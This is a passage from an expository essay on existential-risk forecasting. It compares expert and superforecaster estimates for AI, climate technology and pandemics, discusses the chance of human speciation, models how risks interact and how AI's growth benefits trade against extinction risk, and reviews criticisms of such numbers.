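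By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
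| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster change, but the same expectation made them less accurate on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

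Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on extinction, so these results cannot show which group to trust about 2100.

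The surprises in AI don't settle the disagreement, because it was only partly about the speed of progress. In the tournament, the superforecasters who also answered a later survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent. When they were asked in the survey to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to replace human labour cheaply, would arrive by 2070, their figure rose to 1 per cent. The figure for the experts who answered rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Most superforecasters evidently thought that such AI would probably not kill everyone, and good scores on mathematics tests are weak evidence about whether it would.

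### The missing estimate for enhancement

None of these figures measures the chance that people will change themselves into another species. Ord counts our moral successors as part of humanity, so he does not consider a world of flourishing posthumans a catastrophe. Tournament forecasters estimated the chance that the population would fall below 5,000, so a world of 8 billion people with changed genes would not count. Torres, who stresses that "extinction" has several meanings, cites Ord and the tournament when writing that estimates for this century range from roughly 16 to 30 per cent. But the tournament's medians were 1 and 6 per cent, which do not match that range, and Ord's figure is not an estimate of when *Homo sapiens* will disappear.

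Most of the forecasts also stop around 2100, whereas Kornienko guessed that a deliberate programme to separate two populations would take a thousand years. Most of a decline through falling births would also come after that date, because it would take more than 300 years even at 0.7 children per woman.

An estimate for speciation would have to name a date, such as the year 3000, and a test, such as whether enhanced people could still have children with unedited ones. It would then need the probability of each of these steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

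1. Humanity survives every other hazard for long enough.
2. Editing becomes safe and powerful enough for parents to use it on healthy embryos.
3. People keep adding changes for many generations, despite laws, accidents and changes in fashion.
4. The changes create a barrier to reproduction, or the whole population changes so far that it counts as a new species.
5. Clinics do not help couples to get round the barrier.
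6. Every community that refuses editing dies out or gives in.

The fifth step matters only if humanity splits in two. Uploading needs a separate list, including the chances that emulation works, that it becomes cheap enough for everyone, and that people upload before having children. For either route, the last step is the hardest to estimate because it could depend on whether a single community refuses to take part.

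The published forecasts bear on the first step. If risk continued at the superforecasters' yearly rate for a thousand years, humanity would have an 88 per cent chance of surviving that long. The chance would be 45 per cent at the experts' rate and 16 per cent at Ord's. None of them claims that the risk will stay constant, but if it stayed at the experts' or Ord's rate, something else would probably end the species, or ruin its future, before slow genetic change could end it.

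### How the risks affect one another

Looking at hazards one at a time can mislead, because one disaster can make another more likely or harder to survive. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of a world that cannot spare the resources to deflect an asteroid because it is recovering from a nuclear war. A country hit by a small asteroid might also mistake the explosion for an attack and launch its missiles. The worst known mass extinction, at the end of the Permian period, combined global warming with acidic, oxygen-poor oceans.

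*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes a war between great powers in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. The war is fought with nuclear and biological weapons and made worse by automated systems, so a forecaster could count the deaths under nuclear war, disease or AI. Adding up separate estimates might therefore count the same disaster three times, or leave it out because each specialist assumes another will count it.

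AI could affect nearly every other risk. It might help someone design a pathogen, but it might also speed up the search for a vaccine. Some of the tournament's forecasters thought it could make a nuclear first strike more likely, while others thought it could make one less likely or have little effect. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), one reason to work on AI safety is that safe and powerful AI could reduce existential risk.

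A rough calculation shows how much good AI would have to do. Suppose AI adds a risk a of its own and cuts all other risks from r to k × r. For small risks, the total falls only if

a < (1 − k) × r

Ord's figures for this century are 10 per cent for AI and about 7 per cent for all other risks, so AI would raise the total even if it removed every other danger. The experts' figures are about 3 per cent for each, so AI would have to remove all the other risks to leave the total unchanged. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to remove about 60 per cent of them. These results are approximate because the difference between two medians is not generally the median of the difference. AI would compare better over a longer period, because a safe system could keep reducing other risks after the danger of creating it had passed.

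### Growth against extinction

People might accept some risk from AI because they expect it to make them richer or healthier. The economist Charles Jones modelled this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by a fraction g each year and carries a yearly risk δ of ending the species. Let v be the value people place on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. Society should keep using the technology as long as

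g > δ × v

If growth is 10 per cent a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, the benefit of continuing is 10 per cent of consumption and the expected loss is 6 per cent, so they continue. As they grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when they value it at ten times their yearly consumption.

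The time this takes depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If each doubling of income halves the value of an extra dollar, people continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If each doubling cuts that value to a quarter, they stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they would not start in either case.

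The second society would continue for much longer if it accepted the tournament's forecasts. If the experts' 3 per cent risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the society would continue for 36 years, or for 57 years with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. But the risk from AI may not be spread evenly. If most of it came when somebody first switched on a superintelligence, stopping later would avoid little of it.

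Jones also considers AI that cures diseases and lengthens lives. Even people who care little about extra money might accept a substantial risk of extinction for those benefits, because they would be weighing lives lost against lives saved. Counting all future generations changes the calculation again, because the loss from extinction would then include far more than the lives of the people making the choice.

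*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of science against its dangers. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for future biological catastrophes, but warns that they may be wrong. Using these forecasts is reasonable when nothing better exists, but any errors in them would carry over into the paper's advice about science.

### Criticism of the numbers, and the replies

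Small changes in a question can have an enormous effect on the answer. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and were given different examples. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, argued in response that experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and that superforecasters were used to small probabilities, so both groups were probably less affected than the public. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be as large as the gap between the two groups' estimates for AI.

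The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement unusually concerned with extinction, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. AI Impacts' surveys have a similar weakness, since only 17 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2022 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

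People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for other hazards, such as nuclear war and disease, which suggests that a general sense of how dangerous the world is influenced their answers. Karger and colleagues also suggest that forecasters failed to agree because people look for evidence that supports what they already think when nobody expects to be proved wrong soon. Those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

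Participants who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates for every hazard. Their skill at guessing may not be a sign of better judgement, because superforecasters did well on this measure mainly by predicting one another, and they belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that he met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning and that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander found this account persuasive. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and after considering the results lowered it only to between 20 and 25 per cent. Those who ignore the forecasts because the arguments seem weak may be right, but Alexander admits that people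 with badly mistaken beliefs reason in the same way.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Ord's co-author on natural risks, had earlier judged the chance of an engineered disease killing everyone to be extremely low, though not zero. Ord replies to doubts about precision that he means only to give the right order of magnitude. But the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude, on engineered pandemics.

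Another objection is that the numbers could do harm. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn that people could use such high stakes to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule. The argument for publishing estimates is that people will act on their fears anyway, and others can at least challenge a stated probability. "Extinction is possible" is harder to challenge because it could mean 20 per cent to one person and one in a million to another.

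Better evidence could in principle narrow the disagreement about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mostly about what will happen and what would cause it, less about values or definitions, and seldom about present facts. The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, and this finding may not apply to enhancement, where people disagree about whether the outcome would be bad.

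Surviving until 2100 would do little to settle whether the experts or the superforecasters were right about AI. The experts gave humanity a 97 per cent chance of avoiding extinction by AI and the superforecasters gave it 99.62 per cent, so survival is only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts'. Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the hazards.
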